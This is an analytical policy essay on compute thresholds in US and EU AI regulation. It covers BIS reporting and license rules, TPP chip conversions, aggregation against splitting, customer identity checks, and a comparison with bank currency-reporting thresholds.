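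DeepSeek knows both inputs, but a company renting it the chips would know neither. Suppose Northline Cloud rents 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a customer for 30 days. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the customer can perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the speed and raises the limit to 5.1 × 10^24. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 percent of the peak, which gives 1.0 × 10^24 at 16 bits. If the customer is only running a finished chatbot, the number of training operations is zero. Northline can narrow the range only by asking the customer or monitoring what its software does.

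A cluster's peak speed is much easier to establish. It is the number of operations per second the cluster could perform if every chip ran at full speed, and the owner knows it before switching on the machines. Reporting it discloses nothing about customers, but it also doesn't show how the cluster is used. One operator may rent a huge cluster to hundreds of small businesses, while another uses all of its cluster for a single model.

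A rule can also count the capacity supplied to one customer. Northline knows this figure as soon as the customer reserves the chips, which may be weeks before training starts. But to apply the rule properly, it has to link accounts that belong to the same customer and may have to find out who owns that customer. It also can't tell who is using capacity bought through a reseller. Capacity is a rate, so it doesn't reflect how long the customer keeps the chips. A customer who rents 800 H100s for a weekend has more capacity than one who rents 700 for five years, but the second customer can do about 800 times as much computing.

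Chip-hours and spending both account for how long the chips run. Northline's customer used 720,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.44 million at $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed when it estimated the cost of its own training. Both figures are already on the invoice. But a new chip does several times as much work in an hour as an old one, and prices depend on discounts and shortages. The running total also crosses a threshold only after much of the work is done, unless the customer commits to a large purchase in advance.

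| Quantity | Who can measure it | When | What it reveals about a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in a training run | The developer; a provider can only estimate | Planned total before the run, actual total after | A good deal, if the provider has to check the purpose |
| Cluster's peak speed | The owner or builder | Before the cluster operates | Nothing |
| Capacity supplied to a customer | The provider, or the reseller if there is one | At reservation and throughout | Linked accounts, and often ownership |
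| Chip-hours or spending | The provider's billing department | As use accumulates | Little beyond the invoice |

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers could do much of what AI regulation needs with information they already collect, such as how many chips a customer uses and for how long. That is a reason to define any duty on providers in terms of capacity or chip-hours, and to leave the reporting of total operations to developers.

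### The thresholds as written

The September 2024 notice in the Federal Register applies its first threshold to "any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations". Its examples of operations are integer and floating-point operations (arithmetic on whole numbers and on decimals). Chips usually multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, which the notice counts as two operations. Counting it as one would halve the total. "Training" includes both the initial run and later adjustments to the model, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

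The proposal's threshold applies to any AI model, although the proposal was meant to cover "dual-use foundation models", which it defines as broadly applicable models with at least tens of billions of parameters and potentially dangerous abilities. A retailer that trained an enormous product-recommendation system would therefore have to notify BIS, which would then send it questions about dual-use foundation models even though it had none.

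Executive Order 14110 had a second, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA. BIS left those models to a separate survey. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The resulting duties fall on the model's developer, not on whoever rented out the chips.

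The September proposal's threshold covers a cluster if its machines are "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s" and its theoretical maximum is above 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity". "Transitively" means that if machine A is connected to B and B to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster. "Sparsity" is a technique for skipping zeros in a calculation. Nvidia's advertised speeds often assume sparsity, which doubles them, so excluding it lets an owner have twice as many chips before reporting than if the threshold used those advertised speeds.

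According to a footnote in Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), the executive order had set the networking speed at over 100 Gbit/s. The proposed 300 Gbit/s falls between the speeds of Nvidia's standard servers, which had a 400 Gbit/s connection for each H100 and 200 Gbit/s for each A100, the previous generation. The change may have made little practical difference, because it would take more than 300,000 A100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits. The proposal doesn't say whether to measure each link or a server's total bandwidth. A server with eight 200 Gbit/s links would be under the threshold if each link is measured separately, but well over it if they are added together, at 1,600 Gbit/s.

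The November 2026 license rule counts capacity supplied to customers. It applies when a data center provides more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of chip capacity, to companies of concern, such as those with a Chinese parent. It is unclear, even to specialists, whether the threshold applies to each company or to all of them together. Morrison Foerster describes compute provided to "companies", while the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes compute provided to "an entity". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses both forms in its introduction to the rule. A data center that rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies is above the threshold if their capacity counts together and far below it if each company counts separately. Morrison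 Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up capacity among the issues industry should comment on. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious operator would add the companies together.

According to Wiley, BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export under its rules. The new rule therefore regulates the movement and use of chips, and its threshold depends on chips and not simply on access. This means an exporter has to judge at the time of shipment how much capacity the data center will provide to the companies of concern, possibly before those customers have signed anything.

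The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in most countries receive up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year without a full license. That limit applied to shipments, but it is more than twice the amount BIS now considers "significant" when supplied remotely to Chinese companies.

### Converting the thresholds into chips

The formula for TPP comes from the export-control entry for advanced chips:

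TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each step counts as two operations. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers the chip is working on. For a chip that works at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP and ignores sparsity.

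An H100 performs about 495 trillion of these steps per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,830. At 8 bits it performs twice as many steps on numbers half as long, so the TPP is the same. A total of 12,000,000 TPP therefore takes about 758 chips. Renting that many around the clock at $2 an hour each would cost about $13 million a year, an ordinary budget for a well-funded AI company.

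The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second does not specify a bit length. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, so reaching the threshold takes about 101,000 chips at 16 bits but only 50,500 at 8 bits.

Converting 10^26 operations into a number of chips requires assumptions about time and efficiency. At 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, close to what Meta reported for its largest Llama 3 model, one H100 would need about 70 million hours. A company that wanted to finish in 90 days would need 32,500 of them, at a cost of about $140 million. The 10^23 threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower. Reaching it would take about 100 H100s running for a month and cost $140,000, which a university laboratory could afford.

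Newer chips are faster, so fewer are needed to reach a given threshold. Each chip in Nvidia's GB300 systems, which many operators installed in 2025 and 2026, performs about 2,500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 5,000 trillion at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits.

| Threshold | H100, 16-bit | H100, 8-bit | GB300, 16-bit | GB300, 8-bit | GB300, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations within 90 days, at 40% of peak | 32,500 | 16,200 | 12,900 | 6,400 | 2,100 |
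| 10^20 operations per second | 101,000 | 50,500 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 6,700 |
| 12,000,000 TPP | 758 | 758 | 300 | 300 | 200 |

The relevant figure for the GB300 in the last row is 200, because TPP uses the highest value. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so three racks are enough to cross the threshold. Nvidia's Rubin chip, whose specifications it published in January 2026, performs 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second in training. Its TPP would be 140,000, so 86 chips would be enough.

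The thresholds of 10^20 operations per second and 10^26 total operations cover roughly the same companies, because a cluster just at the first, running at 40 percent of that speed, would complete a 10^26 training run in 29 days. The November 2026 threshold of 12,000,000 TPP covers much smaller customers. One just at that threshold would take more than ten years to complete the same run at 16 bits. DeepSeek, for example, reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but the same processing speed. The run used about a thirtieth of 10^26 operations, and the cluster had at most 4 percent of the capacity in the September proposal. But the cluster's TPP was about 32 million, nearly three times the November 2026 threshold. If DeepSeek had rented those chips from a data center in Malaysia under today's rule, the arrangement would have needed a license.

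### The missing bit length

The bit length matters more with each generation of chips. Choosing between 16 and 8 bits changes the number of H100s in a reportable cluster by a factor of two, while choosing between 16 and 4 bits changes the number of GB300s by a factor of six.

In the September text, "theoretical maximum" suggests using the fastest speed, and so the shortest numbers, while "for AI training" suggests using a bit length that developers actually train with. Most developers used 16 bits in early 2024. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit arithmetic later that year, and Nvidia's researchers have since published training results at 4 bits. A change in training methods alone could therefore have moved the same cluster of 10,000 GB300s from well below the threshold to well above it.

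Tesla said at the end of 2024 that it had finished a training cluster of about 50,000 H100s in Texas. The cluster's computing capacity is half the September threshold at 16 bits and about 99 percent of it at 8 bits. The 1 percent gap is within the rounding of "about 50,000", so it is impossible to tell from the proposal and Tesla's announcement whether Tesla would have had to report.

TPP was designed to avoid this problem, and for the H100 it does. It weights each operation by its bit length, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's TPP. But the GB300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its TPP is 40,000 at 8 bits and 60,000 at 4. A rule that uses TPP at least specifies which figure to use. A rule that uses operations per second could be just as clear if it named a bit length and included a conversion for the others.

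Total operations are less sensitive to the choice of bit length. Training a given model on given data takes about the same number of operations whichever length is used, and only the time changes. Bit length therefore affects how many chips the table lists for a 10^26 run in 90 days, but not whether the developer has crossed the threshold.

### How many models, clusters and customers are above each line

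Counts made after BIS's 2024 figure of zero to 15 companies are mostly estimates, because developers rarely publish how much computing they use. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations. Its *How Many AI Models Will Exceed Compute Thresholds?* (2025) projected that about ten notable models would exceed 10^26 by 2026. The number of companies would be smaller, because several of these models come from the same developers.

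Clusters are easier to see from outside because they need a lot of land and power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) lists xAI's Colossus in Tennessee, with 200,000 chips, as the largest in March 2025. Its capacity exceeds 10^20 operations per second even at 16-bit precision. But the paper's dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so a count of known clusters above the threshold would be a minimum.

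The largest operators have since gone far beyond the threshold. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported that SpaceXAI was nearing 1.44 million AI chips in operation. If each chip were only as fast as an H100, the fleet would have 14 times the threshold capacity at 16 bits and 28 times at 8 bits, though it isn't necessarily a single cluster. Clusters of more than 100,000 chips are now outgrowing single data centers, according to Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. The executive order covered only machines in one data center, a condition that the September proposal dropped. Neither article gives the number of clusters above the threshold, and there doesn't seem to be a reliable count for 2026.

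Even less is known about customers. There seems to be no public count of how many companies with Chinese parent companies rent more than 12,000,000 TPP abroad, or how many customers of any nationality do. Providers treat this information as a commercial secret, and many may not have traced their customers' parent companies. BIS could use license applications to count these customers for future revisions, but the count would cover only the data centers that apply.

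### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

All of these thresholds assume that more computing means more reason for concern. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends that assumption, arguing that training compute is currently the best measure for picking out general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. Training compute correlates with what models can do. A developer can calculate it before training, when the model can't yet be tested, and an outsider with access to the chip records can check the figure. It also tracks cost, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

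They call compute an imperfect proxy and say regulators should not use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. It should serve as a first filter that leads to a notification, and then to tests and risk assessments of the model itself. Putting a harmless model above the threshold does fairly little harm, because its developer only has to file some reports. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is worse, because no notification or tests follow.

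Hooker (2024), then at the AI company Cohere, focuses on that second error. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and is changing too fast, to support a fixed threshold. One of its examples is Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that much smaller models soon outperformed, including Llama 3 8B the following year. By the six-times formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train and Llama about 7 × 10^23. Better data and training methods allowed Llama to outperform Falcon with roughly a fifth of the compute.

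Hooker also points out that developers can improve a model after training by giving it tools or letting it spend longer on each answer. The extra computing happens while the model is in use, so it doesn't count toward a training threshold. This objection has become stronger since 2024, as developers now rely heavily on models that reason at length before answering. There is also no evidence that risk changes at 10^25 or 10^26 operations in a way that it doesn't at other levels.

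The usual reply to the first point is that efficiency helps everyone. A company that can match last year's best model with a fifth of the compute can also use the full amount to train something better, so the most capable models in any given year still tend to be among the largest. This supports using compute to identify the leading models, but it is a much weaker defense of using compute to track a specific dangerous ability. A year or two later, models trained with less compute will have the same ability and fall below the threshold that once caught it. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V3 performed about as well as the leading American models of 2024, yet a threshold of 10^26 operations would not have required anyone to report it.

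The increase in computing used to run models affects some thresholds more than others. The September proposal's definition of training would include reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason at length, but not the computing they use to reason once deployed. A capacity threshold covers both because it counts chips regardless of what they are doing, and the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that its November 2026 rule was about computing power for "training or running" advanced models. But a capacity threshold also counts chips used for other purposes, which is why that rule needs an exemption for recommender systems.

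The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, which cites Hooker, proposes replacing compute thresholds with performance thresholds that change as AI does. The Center, part of the think tank ITIF, argues that a large model may be harmless while a smaller but more capable one is dangerous. It adds that the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the Commerce Department like BIS, recommended judging a model's risk by its capabilities in draft guidelines in July 2024. It also worries that open-source projects may have no clear "owner" to answer BIS's questions.

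Performance is probably a better guide to risk than compute, as Heim and Koessler would largely accept for the later stages of review. But it is hard to use as the trigger for the rules discussed here. The September proposal covers training that companies plan to do in the next six months, when there is no model to test yet. A cloud provider would have even more difficulty, because it would need access to its customer's finished model to run the test. The Center itself acknowledges that the link between capability and harm can be unclear. A performance threshold would also need an agreed set of tests, and developers would have an incentive to make their models score badly on them.

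A rule can combine compute and capabilities, as the EU's AI Act does for developers. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue otherwise, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model based on its capabilities or number of users. When the duty falls on compute providers, they can measure compute but not capabilities. The objections to relying on compute still matter, mainly as a reason not to treat the absence of a report as evidence that a customer's model is safe.

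### Thresholds for checking customers

A threshold can also determine which customers a compute provider has to identify. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), published the same month as Executive Order 14110, proposed that the US government require providers to identify customers who use enough computing to develop the most advanced models. Providers would also keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would work with industry to set the threshold, adjust it over time, and seek similar rules abroad so that customers couldn't avoid the checks by switching to foreign providers.

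Their main argument is that controlling rented computing is more precise than controlling chip sales. Blocking chip sales to a country affects its hospitals as well as its weapons laboratories, and a chip is hard to get back once it is sold. A provider can rent a customer 100 chips but refuse to rent them 10,000, and can end access at any time. The threshold keeps the scheme from burdening most AI developers, who are nowhere near the leading edge.

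California's legislature passed a similar rule in 2024 as part of Senate Bill 1047, which was mainly about the safety duties of AI developers but also had a section for anyone operating a computing cluster. It defined a cluster almost as the executive order did, as machines connected at over 100 Gbit/s with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. The operator would need written procedures for when a customer "utilizes compute resources that would be sufficient to train a covered model". Until 2027, a covered model would be one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of over $100 million at average cloud prices, with a lower threshold for modifying an existing covered model.

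For such a customer, the operator would have to:

- obtain the customer's identity, means of payment, contact details and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the check before each further use on that scale;
- keep the internet addresses and times from which the customer gained access;
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models;
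- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request.

The bill covered both American and foreign customers. To limit the loss of privacy, an operator could ask a company for corporate contact details instead of a named individual's.

The trigger gives no period of time, so any number of chips is "sufficient" if the customer runs them long enough. A thousand H100s would take eight years to perform 10^26 operations at 16 bits, and a hundred would take 80. An operator would presumably have counted only what a customer could do within its contract, but the text left that to the operator's judgment. The cost condition would also have excluded some runs above 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour per H100, a run just over that size costs about $140 million at 16 bits but about $70 million at 8 bits. The 8-bit run would fall outside the definition, even though the model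 might be equally capable.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections was that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, that kept the 10^26 threshold for developers and dropped the duties on cluster operators.

The identity checks in BIS's January 2024 proposal have no volume threshold because they target hackers, who need very little computing. A hacker renting a $10-a-month server with no AI chips uses essentially no computing as measured in TPP. A dollar threshold low enough to include that hacker would exempt very few other people.

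A volume threshold would also mean that Northline had to let customers in first and check them when their usage grew. That works well for AI training, because someone who wants thousands of chips usually has to reserve them and can't finish training in an afternoon. But a hacker may be gone before their total usage is high enough to be worth checking.

The same proposal did set a threshold for its other main duty, reporting foreign customers who train large AI models. BIS left the exact conditions to later interpretive rules. In the meantime, Executive Order 14110 supplied a definition that required both a training run above 10^26 operations and a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second in a single data center.

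## Keeping a threshold from being split or going out of date

Under that definition, a foreign customer could have stayed out of the reports by training across two data centers that each fell short of 10^20 operations per second. Any rule that applies only above a fixed volume gives customers a reason to split their use. Some will do so deliberately, while others will fall below the threshold unintentionally because they rent from several providers when chips are scarce or one offers a discount.

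Drafters respond to splitting with aggregation rules, which specify what a firm must add together before comparing the total with the threshold. They also need a way to revise the threshold, because chips and training methods improve every year.

### Five ways to divide compute

| Division | Example | Aggregation rule | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | One company opens four accounts with 200 chips each | Add accounts with the same owner, payment method or administrator | The provider |
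| Affiliates | Three subsidiaries of one parent rent separately | Add companies with the same ultimate parent | The provider, if it traces ownership |
| Sites | A customer rents half its chips in each of two data centers | Add sites that one operator runs or that a network links | The operator |
| Periods | A customer's heavy use straddles the end of a quarter | Count over any 90 days in a row | The provider |
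| Providers | A customer rents 300 chips from each of three companies | Make the customer report its own total, or combine reports from all three | The customer or a regulator |

Accounts are the easiest to combine. Providers already link them to stop people from claiming a free trial twice, mostly by checking for a shared payment card or login address. They will sometimes link accounts that belong to different customers, for example when a consultancy pays the bills of 40 unrelated clients, so customers need a way to show that they are separate.

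Affiliates are harder to link because they may have different names, payment cards and countries. A drafter could copy a clause from the AI Diffusion Rule, a US export rule that BIS mostly removed in November 2026. The clause barred certain large cloud companies from placing more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside a list of allied countries. According to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, the total included chips owned by the company "and all its subsidiary and parent entities". This was easier to apply than a rule about customers would be, since a company knows its own subsidiaries.

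The September 2024 proposal had no clause like this. It applied to each US company separately, so a corporate group could have put half of a large cluster in each of two subsidiaries. The text doesn't make clear which subsidiary, if either, would have had to report the whole cluster.

Preventing customers from splitting their use between periods is mostly a matter of careful wording. Suppose a rule covers customers who use more than 2 million chip-hours in a calendar quarter, and a customer rents 1,000 chips from mid-February to mid-May. The customer uses 1.08 million chip-hours in each quarter and stays below the threshold, despite using 2.16 million in 90 days. A rolling 90-day count would include this customer, and a billing system can calculate it automatically.

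Developers can divide a training run in the same way. The September 2024 notice in the Federal Register covers "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, but doesn't specify whether to add the operations from a second run that starts from the saved results of the first. The EU's AI Act avoids the problem by counting the cumulative computation used to train a model. California's SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning.

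No rule that makes each provider add up a customer's use can catch customers who divide their use between providers. If three companies each rent a customer 300 H100s, and the threshold is about 758, the customer has 900 but none of the companies files a report, so the regulator has nothing to combine. To catch such customers, the regulator needs providers to report use well below the level that concerns it. If they report at a quarter of that level, a customer needs more than four providers to reach it without being reported. This lower threshold produces more reports, mostly about customers who will never come close to the level of concern. The regulator also has to recognize when several reports concern the same company, which would be easier if all reports identified customers by a common code, such as the legal entity identifiers that financial firms use.

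A partial version of this already exists for chip shipments. According to Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the November 2026 license rule exempts US-headquartered companies from its new license requirement for five countries only if BIS receives monthly reports. BIS can combine those reports across exporters to see where chips went, but they don't show who later rented the chips.

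Customers who divide a single training run between providers also face a technical obstacle, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The start-up Prime Intellect showed in 2024 that it can be done, by training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. By the six-times formula, that took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26. Running a finished model is much easier to divide, because each request can go to a different machine. A threshold on capacity therefore hinders secret training more than secret use.

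### Linked sites, parent companies and later changes

The November 2026 rule covers sites, affiliates and changes over time. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP applies at a single data center or across "linked data centers". These are sites networked so that they can operate as one system, pooling computing power, sharing work and keeping copies of the same data.

That description has no minimum network speed, unlike the September 2024 proposal, which set one of 300 Gbit/s. Leaving it out makes the rule harder to evade. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of US chip controls from a Washington think tank, describes how BIS relied too heavily on connection speed in 2022. Manufacturers could understate the speed or sell chips on which it was "configurable". Nvidia also designed chips with slower connections for the Chinese market, such as the H800s that DeepSeek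 used.

The disadvantage is vagueness. Cloud companies routinely copy data between sites and send traffic to the less busy one, so on a broad reading an operator's entire network could count as linked. On a narrower reading, sites would count only if they could work on one job. Distance doesn't determine whether they can. NVIDIA's *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric* (2026) advertises equipment that lets distant data centers "operate as one coordinated system". It is a sales page, but it suggests that a rule counting each building separately would soon have missed some of the largest systems.

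An operator could disconnect two sites to avoid having them counted together. This loophole would be limited, because a customer would then have trouble using both sites for one large training run, though the customer could still run finished models at each.

Suppose Northline has one data center in Malaysia and another in Singapore. Three subsidiaries of one Shenzhen company rent H100s in these data centers, and each H100 has a TPP of about 15,830. The games subsidiary has 200 chips in Malaysia and 150 in Singapore, the logistics subsidiary has 250 in Malaysia, and the research subsidiary has 300 in Singapore. No other customer has a Chinese parent. The table gives the largest total that Northline would compare with the threshold under each counting method.

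| | Sites counted separately | Sites counted together |
|---|---|---|
| Customers counted separately | 4.7 million TPP (research, Singapore) | 5.5 million TPP (games, both sites) |
| Customers counted together | 7.1 million TPP (either site) | 14.2 million TPP |

Only the last total exceeds 12 million. If the sites are unlinked, or if each subsidiary counts separately, Northline doesn't need a license. BIS has not settled whether to add customers' totals together, so Northline can't be sure whether it needs one, even though it knows every number.

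Under the test based on a customer's headquarters or ultimate parent, all three subsidiaries count as Chinese wherever they are registered, so the parent can't avoid the rule by opening an office in Singapore. But the test doesn't determine whether their chips should be counted together. If the rule adds up the chips of every company of concern, it would also combine those of three unrelated Chinese customers. If it adds up only the chips of companies in the same group, Northline would have to know how its customers are related to each other as well as where their parents are.

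Companies can also move their headquarters. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved to Singapore in 2025. Minority owners are another difficulty, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects data center operators to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the countries of concern, which is broader than the license test. An operator could discover that a Chinese investor holds 30 percent of a customer and not know what to do. Another BIS program has a numerical test, under which subsidiaries at least half owned by blacklisted companies face the same restrictions as their owners. But BIS (2025) suspended that test until November 9, 2026, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, issued that month, prolonged the suspension.

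The rule also covers changes after the chips arrive. Otherwise, an exporter could supply a data center that had no Chinese customers, and the data center could sign some up a month later. BIS puts the duty to get a license on the data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer. A transfer can happen without the chips moving, because US export rules count a change in how an item is used or who uses it within a country as a transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, the duty applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale.

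Northline's total can therefore cross the threshold without a new contract. Connecting the two sites might be enough, as might a Chinese company's purchase of an existing customer. A sensible compliance program would recalculate the total after any such event, though Northline may not learn of a takeover abroad for months.

Industry has until January 2027 to comment on these provisions, and its published objections mostly concern earlier or parallel measures. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that industry groups and foreign governments are wary of the Remote Access Security Act because it would create broad new powers over a service that crosses borders. The chip industry's trade association complained that the AI Diffusion Rule covered mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size" (SIA, 2025). The November rule partly addresses that complaint with its volume threshold and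 carve-out for recommender systems. As chips get faster, more mainstream customers will exceed the threshold, and the rule will do less to address the complaint.

### What happened when banks had a threshold

American banks must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash, a threshold that has been fixed since 1972. If a bank knows that several transactions are by or for the same person on the same business day, it has to add them together. This rule covers different accounts and branches, but a customer can still split transactions between banks or over several days.

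At first it was unclear whether customers who did this broke any law, since only the bank had a duty to report. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to break up transactions to avoid a report. The offense, called structuring, applies even if the money was obtained legally. Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a Nevada casino $160,000, went from bank to bank in the casino's limousine buying cashier's checks for just under $10,000. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within the year.

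Evasion is common enough that structuring, or splitting transactions to stay under a reporting threshold, has long been among the main reasons banks give for reporting a customer as suspicious. Banks report only the cases they notice, so their reports don't measure how many people succeed. Still, the reports show that a threshold needs a second reporting duty, based on judgment, to deal with people who stay just under it.

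The offense also caught people who were hiding nothing. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service seized about $35,000 from a family grocery in Michigan that made frequent deposits below $10,000 because its insurance covered cash only up to that amount. In 2017 a Treasury inspector general reviewed a sample of structuring investigations and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten cases. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

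Evasion would be harder to tell from innocent conduct under a structuring offense for compute than under the one for bank deposits. Few people have an innocent reason to make nine deposits of $9,500, but companies often rent from several clouds to get a better price or to stay online if one fails. Prosecutors would need evidence of intent, such as messages about the threshold. The November 2026 rule doesn't need a new offense, because export law already prohibits acting with intent to evade it.

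The banks' $10,000 threshold has also gone out of date because nobody adjusted it for inflation. In 2023 money, $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $73,000. Banks and other businesses filed more than 20 million currency reports in 2023. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated in December 2024 that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the annual number of reports by at least 90 percent since 2014. It also found that law enforcement had looked up only about 5 percent of the reports filed over the past decade. Investigators still value being able to search the other 95 percent, but banks have to pay to prepare them.

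Inflation took five decades to reduce the real value of the bank threshold sevenfold, while Nvidia's best chip improved more than sevenfold between 2022 and 2026.

### Faster chips and more efficient training

A fixed capacity threshold covers smaller customers every year. Reaching 12,000,000 TPP took about 758 of the 2022 chips and takes 86 of the 2026 ones. Pilz and colleagues found in their 2025 study of AI supercomputers that performance per chip in the leading systems had grown by a factor of 1.6 a year since 2019. If that continues, 34 chips will be enough in 2028, less than half of an Nvidia 72-chip rack. New chips cost more than old ones, so the customer's bill falls more slowly than the number of chips. But probably no one would consider a company that rents half a rack a strategic threat.

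The same thing would have happened to the AI Diffusion Rule. It gave most countries a national allowance of 790,000,000 TPP, equal to roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). That allowance would now equal about 5,600 of Nvidia's newest chips.

In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of computers above a certain speed, but the threshold went out of date as computers got faster. By 1999 it affected an ordinary desktop, Apple's Power Mac G4, and Apple ran a commercial showing tanks guarding the machine. Congress had by then required the president to notify it and wait 180 days before raising the threshold, which was a long time given how quickly computers were improving.

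Thresholds on training operations go out of date as developers learn to get the same results from less computing. Researchers led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.3 × 10^25 two years later, far below the threshold.

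According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, the smallest model to score above 60 percent on a widely used test of knowledge had 540 billion parameters in 2022, while Microsoft's Phi-3-mini reached that score in 2024 with 3.8 billion. Based on published training figures, the larger model took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train and Phi-3-mini about 7.5 × 10^22, a 34-fold reduction. This probably overstates the progress, because a small model can do well on one test without matching the larger model elsewhere.

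The general rate is also in dispute. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested many of the improvements individually and found that most of the gain came from methods that help more at larger scale. Progress for small models was much slower than earlier estimates implied. If so, a fixed threshold goes out of date more slowly for small models than the eight-month figure suggests. But the problem also affects large models. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released six months earlier.

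Some capable models fall below a threshold set in operations, but the number above it keeps growing because developers are also spending more. Epoch AI projects about ten notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 45 to 148 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above the EU's threshold of 10^25. These forecasts extend recent spending trends, so they could be too high if money or electricity runs short.

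An agency therefore can't fix both problems by changing the threshold. Raising it exempts the growing number of developers who are no longer near the leading edge, but also lets more models go unreported that have the dangerous abilities of earlier leading models. Lowering it does the reverse. The drafter has to decide whether the rule is meant to cover the leading developers, in which case the threshold should rise over time, or models with a particular ability, in which case it should fall.

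### Four ways to update the number

The quickest method is an interpretive notice, in which an agency explains what existing text means. The January 2024 proposal would have used interpretive rules to define which AI models providers with foreign customers had to report. But firms get little warning of these notices and may not be able to rely on them. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance on an ownership test it had first adopted in November 2023, as Greenberg Traurig recounts. The guidance told legitimate data centers that they could keep using the chips they had "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Less than six months later, the November 2026 rule gave some of them 90 days to get a license.

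A notice that changed a threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 without taking public comments might also be open to legal challenge, unless the original rule clearly gave the agency the power to make that change by notice. In *Hoctor v. USDA* (1996), the Agriculture Department had required a keeper of lions and tigers to build a fence eight feet high, based on a regulation that required only sound structures. A federal appeals court held that the department could not derive that height by interpreting the regulation and should have taken public comments first.

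Formal rulemaking lets firms see a draft and point out mistakes, but it is slower. BIS issued its first major chip controls in October 2022 and revised them a year later to close loopholes. In the meantime, Nvidia sold its chips with slower links in China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) mentions press reports that BIS would make further updates at least annually. Export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to take comments first, so the November 2026 rule could take effect four days after its release. A reporting rule under another statute might take a year or more.

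An automatic formula is more predictable. From 1976 to 2000, US merger law required companies to notify the government of deals above $15 million. In 2000 Congress raised the threshold to $50 million and tied it to the size of the economy, so companies can roughly predict next year's figure. By 2025 it had reached $126.4 million without further votes.

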